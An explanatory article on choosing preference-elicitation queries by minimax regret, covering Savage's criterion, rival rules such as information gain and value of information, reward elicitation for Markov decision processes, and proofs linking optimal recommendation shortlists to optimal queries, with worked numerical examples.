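# Choosing questions for human overseers by how much they reduce decision regret

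## How a question is chosen by regret, by information or at random

Preference elicitation means asking a person what they value so that another person or a piece of software can choose well on their behalf. Decision analysts do it in interviews, and software does it in travel planning, product configuration and AI systems that act for their users. The overseer is the person whose preferences should settle the choice, and a query is a question the system asks them. A utility function gives each option a number for how good it is for the overseer. If the system had these numbers, it would choose the option with the highest one, but it starts without them and can ask for only a few.

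Learning someone's preferences in full would take far more questions than anyone will answer. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, modelled a car rental with 26 attributes, from manufacturer to luggage space. The attributes combine in about 62 billion ways, and even a compact utility function over them has 435 separate values. Surveys usually stop at around ten comparisons to avoid tiring people, according to Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. They had talked with the officials who allocate housing to homeless people in Los Angeles, who could choose between two allocation policies but found it very hard to spell out in full how they trade fairness against efficiency.

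Ten answers cannot determine 435 numbers, but they may be enough to settle one decision, because many of the numbers don't affect it. The choice of queries therefore matters a great deal. The system can choose queries at random, or choose those that reveal the most about the overseer's values, or those that most improve the decision. Regret-based elicitation takes the third approach. The system asks the queries that most reduce the worst loss its decision could cause, and it stops when that loss is low enough.

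### Regret, max regret and minimax regret

Regret is the value lost by taking one option when another was better, under a given utility function. If a plan worth 5 to the overseer goes ahead when a plan worth 9 was available, the regret is 4.

A system that does not know the utility function cannot compute this directly. What it has is the feasible set, written U, which contains every utility function still consistent with the answers so far. Boutilier and colleagues build the criterion from U in three steps:

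- Pairwise regret of x against y: R(x, y) = the maximum, over all u in U, of u(y) − u(x)
- Max regret of x: MR(x) = the maximum, over all options y, of R(x, y)
- Minimax regret: MMR(U) = the minimum, over all options x, of MR(x)

Suppose an opponent waits until the system has chosen x, then picks the utility function and rival option that make x look worst, from everything the answers still allow. MR(x) is how much worse x is than that rival under that utility function. The system recommends the option with the smallest MR, and MMR(U) is that smallest value.

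The arithmetic is easy when U consists of a separate range for each option, with no links between the ranges. The pairwise regret of x against y is then the top of y's range minus the bottom of x's. Take three plans:

| Plan | Lowest value | Highest value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| C | −6 | 3 | 9 − (−6) = 15 |

The system recommends A, and the minimax regret is 3. This guarantees that A is at most 3 units worse than the best plan, wherever the overseer's true values lie within these ranges.

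People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome alone. The two agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out, because minimax regret compares each outcome with the best achievable in the same circumstances. Maximin favours plan B, which is never worth less than 5, while minimax regret favours plan A because an overseer who gets B might have had 4 units more.

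Machine learning also has a second quantity called regret. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) covers algorithms that act repeatedly and learn as they go. Their regret is their total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of some comparator, such as the best single option in hindsight. In a bandit problem, the algorithm sees only the result of the option it tried, so trying a poor option gives it information but also adds to its regret. Suppose plan A is really worth 8 and plan B 6, and a system carries out one of them on each of 100 days. If it tries B on ten days before settling on A, its bandit regret is 20, though the regret of its final decision is zero. In elicitation, only that final decision counts. A query takes up the overseer's time, but the system can learn what plan B is worth without anyone carrying it out.

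### From Savage's criterion to a rule for asking

The criterion comes from statistics, where Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the act whose worst result is least bad. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) restated the rule in terms of what the person loses by not knowing the facts. Savage called this quantity "loss" and disliked the name "regret" as "charged with emotion", but "regret" became the usual term.

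Savage's argument for judging choices by regret instead of worst result matters for asking questions, because information can be worthless under the worst-result rule and still have value under regret. Suppose a person is about to climb a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit whatever the old one's condition. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not. Judged by worst result, the person should buy the new ladder, and no inspection of the old one can help, however reliable or cheap, because the old ladder may still turn out to be defective and the person would then lose 1 unit. Judged by regret, an inspection can help. Buying when the old ladder is sound gives up 2 units, so buying has a max regret of 2, and a perfect inspection reduces that to zero.

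Savage never thought the minimax regret rule could be defended categorically, and in a preface dated 1971 he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. One well-known difficulty is that adding a plan the rule rejects can change which of the other plans it recommends. Suppose a plan D, worth anything from −20 to 10, is added to the three plans. Its max regret is 29, so the system will not recommend it. But because D could be worth 10, the max regret of A rises to 6 and that of B to 5, and the recommendation moves from A to B.

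The step from choosing acts to choosing queries came in 2001. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, were mainly concerned with a compact way to write down utility functions, and added a procedure for filling in the missing numbers by asking. In outline it runs like this:

1. Compute the minimax regret of the feasible set and the option that achieves it.
2. If the regret is below a chosen threshold, recommend that option and stop.
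3. Otherwise score the available queries. If none promises an improvement greater than the cost of asking it, recommend and stop as well.
4. Ask the query with the best score, remove from U every utility function that contradicts the answer, and return to step 1.

An answer can only shrink U, so the minimax regret never rises if the overseer answers truthfully. The 2001 paper scores a query by the improvement it guarantees, which is the current minimax regret minus the minimax regret after the least helpful answer.

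The score is myopic because it treats each query as if it were the last. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman acknowledged that it can miss a sequence of queries that reduces regret even though no single query in it does. They also doubted that planning for the worst answer is always right, and later work supported this doubt.

### The rival rules

Random selection is the simplest alternative. The system draws queries at random from a pool and updates U in the same way. Because choosing a query requires no computation, a more complex method is worth using only if it performs better.

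Generic active learning aims to reduce uncertainty about the utility function as a whole, whatever decision it will serve. Its usual yardstick is information gain, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. It requires a probability distribution over utility functions. Writing H for the uncertainty in that distribution, the information gain of a query is

IG(q) = H(before asking) − the average of H(after the answer), weighted by how likely each answer is.

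A yes-or-no question can yield at most one bit of information, and it yields exactly one when the overseer's values determine the answer and both answers are equally likely. A cruder, related method, which Boutilier and colleagues call "halve largest gap", needs no probabilities. The overseer is asked whether the value with the widest remaining range lies above the midpoint of that range.

Value of information looks at the decision, as regret-based elicitation does, but it averages over the possibilities instead of guarding against the worst one. It too needs probabilities:

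VOI(q) = the average, over the answers, of the best expected utility after hearing the answer − the best expected utility now.

The penalty for asking is then subtracted separately. Expected regret, which is regret averaged over the distribution, equals the average value of the truly best option minus the average value of the option the system takes. Asking a query does not change the first term, so any increase in expected utility reduces expected regret by the same amount. Choosing the query with the highest value of information is therefore the same as choosing the one that most reduces expected regret.

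Boutilier and colleagues use the worst case because averages are often unavailable. A believable distribution over the utility functions of a wide class of users is hard to construct and awkward to compute with, while upper and lower bounds are much easier to get. Max regret is also an upper bound on expected regret under any distribution on the feasible set. Some clients want such a bound; in procurement, people using automated elicitation have objected to even a small chance of leaving "money on the table" and have wanted a guarantee about the amount. However, the system may use queries to rule out a loss that was never likely. Value of information is the more natural choice when good probabilities exist and an occasional large loss is tolerable.

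### Three queries about three plans

Plans A, B and C show how much the rules' choices can differ. In this example, the system can ask whether a plan is worth at least the midpoint of its range. For the rules that need probabilities, it also treats every value within a range as equally likely and the three plans' values as independent.

| Query | Minimax regret after yes | Minimax regret after no | Bits about the values | Bits about which plan is best | Value of information |
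|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A worth at least 6.5? | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Is B worth at least 6? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Is C worth at least −1.5? | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer to the query about A is yes, A is worth between 6.5 and 9. B is worth at most 7, so the system's regret from staying with A is at most 0.5. If the answer is no, A is worth at most 6.5, and the system does better to switch to B, which is worth at least 5. Its regret is then at most 1.5. Either answer at least halves the maximum regret the system started with.

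Asking about C cannot reduce the minimax regret, because C is worth at most 3 and A at least 4, so C cannot be the best plan. But C has the widest range of the three, so a system that halves the largest gap asks about C first and uses three of its first five queries on it. Asking about B helps only if the answer is no, which lowers the minimax regret to 2. A yes leaves it at 3.

All three queries give the same information gain about the values. Each splits a range into two equally likely halves and so yields exactly one bit, which means a system that ranks by bits has to break the tie some other way. Random selection does no worse here. If it asks the three queries in random order, the useful one comes second on average.

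Value of information separates A's query from the other two. Before asking, the system expects A to be worth 6.5 and B to be worth 6. If the answer about A is yes, it expects 7.75 from A. If the answer is no, it expects only 5.25 from A, so it switches to B for 6. The average of 7.75 and 6 is 6.875, a gain of 0.375 over the original 6.5, and expected regret falls from about 0.43 to 0.06. B's query has no value on this measure, because even a yes only raises B's expected worth to 6.5, the same as A's.

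The threshold in a query matters as well as the plan it asks about. If the system had asked whether plan A is worth at least 6, the minimax regret would have been 1 after either answer, which is a better guarantee than the midpoint gives. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) explains how to find such thresholds. As the threshold t rises, the regret left after a yes never rises and the regret left after a no never falls, so the best guarantee is where the two curves meet. For plan A the curves are 7 − t and t − 5 around that point, and they meet at t = 6. For plan B the best threshold is 6.5, which guarantees a regret of at most 2.5, and for plan C no threshold helps.

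The loop then repeats. If the system asked about 6.5 and the answer was no, its minimax regret is still 1.5. Asking next whether A is worth at least 6 lowers that to 1, whatever the answer. A system set to accept a possible loss of 1 stops there, even though it still has almost no information about C.

### Learning which option is best

A defender of information gain can fairly reply that the system should count only bits about which plan is best, not bits about the plans' values. This removes most of the waste. Before any query, A has a 60 percent chance of being the best plan and B has 40 percent. A yes to the query about A raises A's chance to 97.5 percent and a no lowers it to 22.5 percent, so the query provides half a bit. The query about B only moves A's chance to 50 or 70 percent, and the query about C provides zero bits.

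This measure still ignores the size of the loss. For example, an assistant might be booking a flight to Newcastle for a traveller who has not said whether they mean the English or the Australian city, or whether they want a window or an aisle seat. The assistant is 90 percent sure they mean the English city and thinks either seat equally likely. The traveller's loss is 100 units if the city is wrong and 1 if the seat is wrong. Asking about the seat gives one bit of information about which booking is best, while asking about the city gives only 0.47, because the assistant is already fairly sure of the city. So a system that maximises information about the best option asks about the seat, which lowers the max regret of its booking from 101 to 100. Asking about the city would have lowered it to 1. Value of information also favours asking about the city, since the answer cuts expected regret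 from 10.5 to 0.5.

Vayanos and colleagues also argue that existing methods for eliciting preferences are mostly designed to get unbiased estimates of preferences or to reduce the uncertainty around those estimates, and that few choose queries to improve the recommendation itself.

### What happened with simulated overseers

Wang and Boutilier compared several scores on a simulated bidding agent that had to choose among 27 ways of bidding for three goods, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The score from 2001, which counts only the worst answer, stalled in every run after at most five queries, with the average minimax regret still at 0.8. If one of a query's two answers brings no gain, as in plan B above, the guaranteed improvement is zero, even though the other answer might help a great deal. Once this is true of every query, the system has no reason to ask any of them.

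Their remedy was to weight the improvement after each answer by the probability of that answer. Within 20 queries, this score brought the average minimax regret below 0.1 and the true regret, which only the experimenters could see, close to zero. Random queries did reasonably well on this small problem but had trouble eliminating regret entirely, and they fell further behind when the agent had four goods and 81 ways of bidding. The probabilities only influence which questions are asked. The recommendation still rests on the worst case, so a poor guess about the probabilities leads to extra queries but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

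Boutilier and colleagues used a car-rental problem to compare choosing questions by regret with reducing uncertainty in general. The general strategy asked about the value with the largest gap between its upper and lower bounds, to halve that gap. The regret-based one, called the current solution strategy, asked about the values that matter most to the recommended car and to the rival that could beat it by the most. With simulated customers who always answered accurately, the current solution strategy cut average minimax regret from 18 percent of the best achievable utility to under 2 percent in 80 queries. Halving the largest gap did poorly because it used queries on combinations of features that no available car had.

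## Eliciting the reward function of a planning agent

Many systems that act for people make a series of choices, rather than a single one like choosing a rental car, and each action affects what they can do next. A home-care system, for instance, may have to decide whether to prompt a person with dementia who has paused halfway through washing their hands. To plan well, it needs a reward value for every combination of situation and action, and few carers could supply them all. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, of the University of Toronto, applied regret-based elicitation to such problems in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009).

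A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of such problems. It has a set of states, which are the situations the system can be in, and a set of actions. It also gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function r gives the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones, because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ just below 1. The best policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

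Regan and Boutilier assume that the system knows everything except the rewards. Software can often learn the probabilities from data, but it can rarely learn from them how much someone values an outcome. Each reward starts with a lower and an upper bound, and the feasible set contains every reward function within those bounds.

The mathematics describes a policy by its visits. Write f(s, a) for the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

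value of the policy = the sum, over all s and a, of f(s, a) × r(s, a).

A policy that serves four meals on average earns, on average, four times the reward for serving one meal. The reward for something the policy never does does not affect its value.

### The worst case for a whole plan

Suppose a hospital robot starts its morning at the depot. It can spend the morning counting stock there, which is worth 5, or drive to the ward, which is worth nothing in itself. On the ward it has time either to collect linen, worth 3, or to serve meals. The system knows only that serving meals is worth somewhere between 0 and 10. (Discounting makes no difference to the point, so the example leaves it out.)

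Driving to the ward to collect linen has a max regret of 7, because linen is worth 3 and meals could be worth 10. Planning software usually works through a problem one step at a time, which here gives 9. Leaving the depot loses up to 2, when meals are worth 3 or less and counting stock would have been better. Choosing linen on the ward loses up to 7, when meals are worth 10. Adding these losses overstates the max regret, because no single value for meals produces both.

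The imaginary opponent who picks the worst case must therefore choose one reward function and keep it for the whole plan. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, write that an opponent who can choose again at every step has "too much power" and the resulting policies may be too cautious. They instead let the opponent change the values only every n steps. In simulated rescue, medical and underwater-navigation problems, a larger n gave better policies but took longer to compute.

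Rigter and colleagues also state that the step-by-step calculation is exact when the unknown values are independent. The robot's morning is a counterexample, because it has only one unknown value and the calculation still gives 9 for the linen plan instead of 7.

### Finding the policy with the smallest max regret

With f for the visits of the recommended policy and g for those of a rival, minimax regret becomes

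Minimax regret (MMR) is the minimum over f of the maximum over g and r of the sum of [g(s, a) − f(s, a)] × r(s, a).

If each reward has its own separate range, the worst reward function for any pair of policies is easy to find. It sets a reward to the top of its range wherever the rival policy visits more often than the recommended one, and to the bottom wherever it visits less often. The problem is hard because there are so many possible rivals. Ten states with five actions each allow nearly ten million policies, not counting those that choose randomly between actions.

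Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all by alternating between two smaller problems:

1. The master problem keeps a short list of worst cases, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy. It finds the policy with the smallest max regret against the cases on the list.
2. The subproblem takes that policy and searches all feasible reward functions and all rivals for the pair that makes it look worst. If this pair gives a higher regret than the master problem found, it goes on the list and the master problem runs again.

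The master problem's figure can be too low, because the list may lack the case that matters. The subproblem's figure is the true max regret of one particular policy, so the minimax regret cannot be higher than that. Once the two figures agree, no policy can do better. For the robot this takes three rounds:

| Round | Policy from the master problem | Its max regret on the list so far | Worst case from the subproblem | True max regret |
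|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count stock | 0 (empty list) | Meals are worth 10; the rival serves meals | 5 |
| 2 | Serve meals | 0 | Meals are worth 0; the rival counts stock | 5 |
| 3 | Toss a coin between the two | 2.5 | Either of the cases above | 2.5 |

The answer is a randomised policy, as it often is under minimax regret. A coin toss halves the largest expected loss under any single reward function, but the robot may still lose 5 on a particular morning.

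### Which reward to ask about

The system asks bound queries of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range. Either answer halves the range. What remains is to choose the state and action, and Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules that had competed on the car-rental problem. Both start from the gap:

- Gap: Δ(s, a) = the highest feasible r(s, a) − the lowest feasible r(s, a)
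- Halve the largest gap: ask about the pair with the largest Δ(s, a)
- Current solution strategy: ask about the pair with the largest value of f(s, a) × Δ(s, a) or g(s, a) × Δ(s, a), whichever is higher, where f is the recommended policy and g is the rival that makes it look worst

Multiplying a gap by the number of visits shows how much of the uncertainty about a policy's total value comes from that one reward. Suppose the robot's planning now covers a whole week, and four of the unknown rewards look like this:

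| Reward for | Range | Gap | Visits, recommended policy | Visits, rival | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a meal | 2 to 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 54 |
| Charging in the corridor | 0 to 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Collecting linen | 1 to 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Crossing the car park in snow | −25 to 5 | 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

A system that halves the largest gap asks its first three queries about the car park, although the robot will hardly ever cross it in snow. The first of these queries can reduce the recommended policy's regret against this rival by at most 1.5 (0.1 visits times 15 units). Under the current solution strategy, the system instead asks whether serving a meal is worth at least 5. If the answer is no, the top of the range falls from 8 to 5, and because the rival serves five more meals than the recommended policy, the regret falls by 15. If the answer is yes, the regret against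 this rival doesn't change, but the answer may still help, because policies that serve more meals now look better and the system can switch to one of them.

The strategy is a rule of thumb that can go wrong, as the charging row shows. Both policies charge in the corridor ten times, so the charging reward cancels out when the system compares them. It still has the second-largest weighted gap in the table. If its range were twice as wide, the system would ask about charging first, even though neither answer would change the regret against this rival. Weighting each gap by the difference between the two policies' visits would avoid this mistake.

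Halving the largest gap has a better guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues proved that with n unknown values and an initial total uncertainty m, the rule brings minimax regret down to ε or less within n × log₂(m/ε) queries. A similar bound holds for policies, because a policy's discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Minimax regret therefore cannot exceed the largest gap times 1/(1 − γ), and the rule steadily shrinks that gap. But the guarantee improves slowly, since with 50 rewards whose gaps are equal, halving them all once takes 50 queries.

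### Results in simulation

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using a hidden reward function to answer the queries. With the current solution strategy, the recommended policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50 queries. Minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100, which proves that the policy is optimal regardless of the remaining uncertainty about the rewards.

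The current solution strategy reduced regret faster than halving the largest gap, even though it left 67.8 percent of the initial reward uncertainty in place and halving the largest gap left only 15.6 percent. Judging the two strategies by how much they revealed about the rewards would therefore have favored the one that reduced regret more slowly.

The second test was a problem in managing computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs. About 200 queries were enough, and they covered only 12 percent of the pairs, or about 108 rewards, with fewer than two queries each on average. In this field, a program may supply the reward instead of a person. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, give the field as an example where rewards take a lot of computation to obtain, so saving queries matters even when no person has to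 answer them.

Regan and Boutilier later simulated the home-care system from the start of this section in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. The system guides a person with dementia through a 14-step task, and it can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. The designers know roughly that finishing the task is good and that delays and intrusive prompts are bad, but a caregiver has to say how these compare. The model has about 3,000 state-action pairs, but only 12 unknown numbers, because the rewards are sums of a few components, such as the penalty for each level of prompt. Using the current solution strategy, weighted here by the recommended policy's visits alone, the system cut the guaranteed limit on regret to 20 percent of its starting value after about 12 queries and found the optimal policy after about 60.

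| Problem | Unknown rewards | Queries needed | Queries per unknown reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 50 | under 100 | under 2 |
| Computing resources | 900 | about 200 | about 0.2 |
| Prompting a person with dementia | 12 | about 60 | about 5 |

The number of unknown rewards is a poor predictor of the number of queries needed. Most of the 900 rewards in the computing problem did not affect the choice of policy, so the system could ignore them. The 12 numbers in the prompting problem each apply in many states, which probably explains why the system had to determine them more precisely. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier later developed query rules for rewards that break down into components in this way.

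### Why maximin is a poor guide to questions

Most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used maximin, and maximin policies are easier to compute. But Regan and Boutilier report that minimax regret is "empirically a much more effective driver of elicitation". One reason, which Savage gave with the ladder, is that information can be worthless under maximin and still have value under regret.

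The robot's morning is such a case. Under maximin, the robot counts stock, and asking whether serving meals is worth at least 5 cannot raise the guaranteed value above 5. But either answer settles the decision, so minimax regret falls from 2.5 to zero.

### The cost of exact computation

The system has to recompute minimax regret after every answer, while a person waits for the next question. The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much harder because it has to choose the rewards and the rival policy together, and the value depends on their product. The 2009 study handled it with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values. Solving the subproblem was the main bottleneck, and Regan and Boutilier described the method's scaling as poor.

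No shortcut is likely to remove the difficulty altogether. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. When the rewards are known, a computer can find the best policy easily. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for policies that do not randomise and a finite list of possible models. The paper's new exact solver proves its answer optimal substantially more often than earlier methods do, but it still searches a space that grows exponentially.

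They also studied what happens if planners prepare several policies and choose among them once they know which model is true. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, often bringing it to nearly zero. Choosing between two policies takes only one yes-or-no answer, provided someone can answer the right question.

Choosing good questions doesn't require exact regret. On the car-rental problem, Boutilier and colleagues found that the current solution strategy took 83 seconds per query on average with exact computation. When they stopped each calculation after five seconds and used the best answer found so far, the queries were virtually as effective. A faster rule compared the car with the highest possible value and the car with the highest guaranteed value, then asked about the widest gap among their features. It took a tenth of a second per query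 and worked almost as well, but without calculating regret at each step, the system can't determine when it can stop.

The rival that makes a policy look worst must itself be optimal under some feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier call such policies nondominated. If the system has a list of them, it can solve one small linear program per policy instead of the hard subproblem. This was the most useful time saving for policies, and on test problems with three to seven states it took roughly a tenth as long as the original method.

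The list of nondominated policies can get very long, however. In problems with 64 states, it averaged about two policies when the reward function had two unknown numbers and about 6,100 when it had eight. Compiling the longer list took around 22 hours. A partial list introduces a limited error. If the best policy on the partial list is worth at most ε less than the true best under every feasible reward function, the computed minimax regret is at most ε too low, and the recommended policy's max regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. With 256 states and six unknown numbers, a partial list of 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2 percent. The computer needed under two hours to prepare the list but could do so before the first question, and each regret calculation afterwards took under 0.4 seconds.

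A system that underestimates its possible loss could stop asking too early. For the prompting system, Regan and Boutilier therefore added the error limit to the computed regret before deciding whether to stop. In the ten seconds a caregiver might spend thinking about an answer, the program also removed policies that earlier answers had ruled out and added new ones. Without these updates, the guaranteed limit stopped falling at about 18 percent of its starting value after 40 queries, and the system could never prove that it had found the best policy.

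### From simulated answers to real overseers

All these answers came from software that computed them without error from its own reward function. One wrong answer from a real overseer can permanently remove the true reward function from the feasible set, so noise in the answers seriously harms the current solution strategy. The problems were also small. A few thousand state-action pairs are enough for a prompting system with a handful of variables, but a system that works from camera images or free text has far more states than anyone can list.

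The 2009 study did not compare regret with information gain either. Halving the largest gap is only a crude proxy for information gain, and a method that measured information about which policy is best would also have avoided many of the wasted queries. The results show that a system can find the best policy while learning little about the rewards, but they don't show that choosing queries by regret works better than the strongest information-based rule.

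Bound queries are also hard to answer. Few people could say whether a second verbal prompt after a short delay is worth at least −3.5. Boutilier and colleagues explain that decision analysts turn such questions into comparisons with a gamble. The person says whether they would prefer a given outcome for certain or a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst one otherwise. This avoids asking for a value directly, but the person still has to judge probabilities. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Weng and Zanuttini ask for no numbers and have a tutor compare sequences of rewards while the planning algorithm runs.

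In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people which of two patients should get a heart confuses means with ends. They instead asked participants to compare the overall outcomes of a policy, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. Each participant answered roughly 40 queries on average. Measured by the participants' combined preferences, the policy the researchers then computed reached 95 percent of the best value achievable with hindsight, while the current US policy reached 66 percent.

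Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately tried to learn each person's preferences in full, including preferences between outcomes that no current policy can produce. They wanted a utility function that would still be usable after changes in donor supply, patients and medical practice. Regret-based elicitation does not provide such a function. If the hospital in the example closed its corridor and the robot had to cross the car park every day, the system would have to go back to the overseer and ask about snow.

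## What can be proved about the choice and number of questions

A proof about how a rule performs covers every problem that meets its assumptions, not just the problems someone has simulated. Researchers have proved results about which query to ask next and how many queries an overseer will have to answer. Both kinds of result depend heavily on their assumptions, and some of the guarantees are very weak.

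### The best shortlist is also the best comparison

Online shops often show a customer several products at once. The customer can buy one, or click on a favourite so that the shop can refine its suggestions. The display is both a recommendation and a query. These purposes seem to conflict, because a good recommendation relies on existing information about the customer's preferences, while a good query should resolve some of the remaining uncertainty.

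Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, proved that there is no such conflict when the overseer picks a favourite from a list of fixed length. The best list to recommend is also the best list to ask about, at least if the system looks only one query ahead. For a list S, the regret version of the result compares two quantities:

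- Regret of S as a shortlist: SMR(S) = the maximum, over all u in U and all options y, of u(y) − the value of the best option in S under u
- Regret of S as a query: WR(S) = the maximum, over the possible answers, of the minimax regret that remains after the answer

An overseer who is shown a shortlist gets their favourite option from it. If the list is used as a query instead, the system learns which option is the favourite and can then recommend any option, including one that was not on the list.

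In the first example, plans A, B and C are worth 4 to 9, 5 to 7 and −6 to 3. The shortlist of A and B has zero regret because C can never be the best plan. Asking "A or B?" therefore lowers the minimax regret from 3 to zero, whereas the best question about a single plan's value is guaranteed to lower it only to 1.

Viappiani and Boutilier work through a case with five options, each scored on two features. An option's value is w times its first score plus (1 − w) times its second, where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1.

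| Option | First score | Second score | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the system had to recommend one option now, it would choose option 5, with a minimax regret of 0.5. A pair does much better, provided it is the right pair:

| Pair | How a system might arrive at it | Regret as a shortlist | Regret as a query |
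|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Finding the best shortlist | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 and 5 | Current solution strategy | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 5 | Taking the two lowest max regrets | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 3 and 5 | Finding a query that ties for best | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Options 1 and 4 each have a high max regret alone, but one of them is always close to the best. Options 3 and 5 make an excellent query but a very poor shortlist, so the result doesn't hold in reverse.

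### How the proof works

The argument has four steps:

1. Asking about a list is at least as good as offering it. Once the overseer has picked a favourite, the system can recommend that option, or a better one if it exists. So WR(S) ≤ SMR(S).
2. Take any query S and write down what the system would recommend after each answer. Call this new list T(S). If S contains options 3 and 5, the system would recommend option 1 to an overseer who picks 3, and option 4 to one who picks 5. T(S) is therefore options 1 and 4.
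3. Offering T(S) is at least as good as asking S. After asking S, the system assigns the overseer one option from T(S), but an overseer who is offered T(S) can take whichever they like best. So SMR(T(S)) ≤ WR(S).
4. If some query were better than the best shortlist, step 3 would turn it into an even better shortlist. That is impossible, so no query is better.

The Bayesian version uses averages instead of worst cases. The value of S as a shortlist is the value to the overseer of their pick from S, averaged over utility functions. Its value as a query is its value of information plus the best expected utility before asking. The same four steps work when there is no noise.

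The result also saves computing time. To score a query directly, the system has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer, a step it can skip when scoring a shortlist. With n options, skipping it cuts the work by a factor of about n.

A still faster method builds the list one option at a time, always adding the option that helps most. Viappiani and Boutilier show that, for pairs and accurate answers, it achieves at least 75 percent of the best pair's expected utility. That minimum can be less than the system would get without asking anything. In the five-option case with every w equally likely, the best pair is worth 0.674, so the guaranteed minimum is about 0.51, while the best single option is worth 0.55.

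### When the overseer picks the wrong option

The regret version of the proof assumes that the overseer always picks their true favourite. The Bayesian version can include mistakes, and the result then depends on what kind of mistakes people make:

| Response model | How the overseer errs | Is the best shortlist also the best query? |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Never | Yes |
| Constant noise | Picks each inferior option with the same small probability, however bad it is | Yes, among lists of up to k options |
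| Logistic noise | Errs more often when options are close in value | Approximately |

The words "up to" are necessary when noise is constant, because a longer list gives the overseer more ways to make a mistake and a shorter one may therefore be better.

Under logistic noise, a number γ sets how reliable the overseer is. The overseer picks the worse of two options about 27 percent of the time if their values differ by 1/γ, and less than 1 percent of the time if they differ by 5/γ. The overseer therefore makes frequent mistakes only when the options are close in value. For pairs, the value of the best shortlist is at most 0.279/γ below that of the best query.

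Viappiani and Boutilier point out that this bound is small, since an overseer comparing two options that differ by 0.279/γ would get it wrong 43 percent of the time. But noise also makes queries less valuable. In the five-option case with γ = 1, the best query has a value of information of 0.020, far below the bound of 0.279. The best shortlist is now options 1 and 2, and asking about them is worth 0.005, a quarter as much as the best query. With γ = 10, options 1 and 4 are again both the best shortlist and the best query. The best shortlist is therefore a dependable query for an overseer who is usually right, but it can be a poor one for an overseer who is often wrong.

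### A guaranteed rate that lost in practice

Halving the largest gap reduces regret to ε or less within n × log₂(m/ε) queries, where m is the total uncertainty at the start. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by considering the option with the highest possible value. No rival can be worth more than the top of that option's range, so recommending it loses at most the width of the range. That width never exceeds the total uncertainty, which at least halves every n queries.

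The car-rental problem has n = 435 unknown values. The rule needs at least about 1,400 queries to guarantee that minimax regret falls to a ninth of its starting value. In simulation, the current solution strategy achieved a reduction of that size in 80 queries, but without any guarantee.

The guarantee is weak because it has to cover the hardest case. Boutilier and colleagues describe one in which every feature contributes separately to the total, all the gaps are equal and every combination of features is available. Every unknown value then matters equally, and regret cannot fall faster than the guaranteed rate. A real catalogue is easier because many combinations don't exist and a few features determine most comparisons.

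A system can have both speed and a guarantee by alternating between the two rules. If every second query halves the largest gap, the guarantee still holds with twice as many queries, because the queries in between can only narrow the gaps.

### When no single answer changes the decision

Suppose an assistant is booking a venue for two workshops on different days. The Annex can host both in the morning or both in the afternoon. It is worth 10 if the overseer wants both workshops at the same time of day, and 0 otherwise. The Hall is free all day and worth 6 either way. The assistant would book the Hall, which has a maximum regret of 4.

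The assistant can ask whether the first workshop should be in the morning, and whether the second should. Neither answer alone reveals whether the two times match. The minimax regret after one answer is still 4, and if all four combinations are equally likely, either question alone has zero value of information. A myopic system therefore asks neither question and books the Hall. Yet the two answers together would reduce the minimax regret to zero and raise expected utility from 6 to 8.

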